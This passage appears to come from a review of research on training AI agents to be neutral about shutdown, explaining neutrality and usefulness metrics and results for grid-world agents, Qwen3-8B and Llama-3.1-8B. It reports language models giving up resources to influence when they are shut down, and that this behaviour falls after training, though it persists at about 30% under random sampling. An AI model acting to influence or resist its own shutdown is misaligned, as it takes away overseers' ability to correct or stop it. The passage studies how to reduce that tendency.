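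*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* identifies a similar problem in the human choices that developers use to train models. A person who must choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time and appear irrational. Large models are more decisive than small ones, which is still some evidence against widespread gaps in their preferences, because random answers would make them look less decisive.

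### Training models to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and others try to remove the motive for resistance instead of offsetting it with other incentives. The earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, describes training simple agents in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the training to more complex agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method lowers the reward each time an agent repeats a run length it has already chosen, so the agent does best by varying the length and performing well at whichever length it chooses.

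They score agents on two measures, which Thorstad sets out. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run and the sum covers every available length l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness compares the agent's performance at each length with the best possible performance at that length, then averages the results according to how often the agent chooses each length. If it chooses each of two lengths half the time, and gets all the available coins in short runs but only 60% in long ones, its usefulness is 0.8.

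The grid-world agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm, and the language models came close to maximum usefulness. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports a test unlike those in training, where the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
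|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

How safe the trained Qwen looks depends on how people have it choose between options. It almost never gives something up to influence shutdown when it always takes its most likely option, but it does so about 30% of the time when it chooses at random according to its probabilities.

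The high usefulness scores don't include the safety tax Thorstad describes, because they compare each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness.

A neutral model places no value on non-resistance itself, so neutrality differs from deference. The model avoids interfering with shutdown because interference uses up resources, which is also the idea behind Timestep Dominance. The trained models could influence shutdown only by using up resources, so we can't infer from their restraint what they would do if interference used none.
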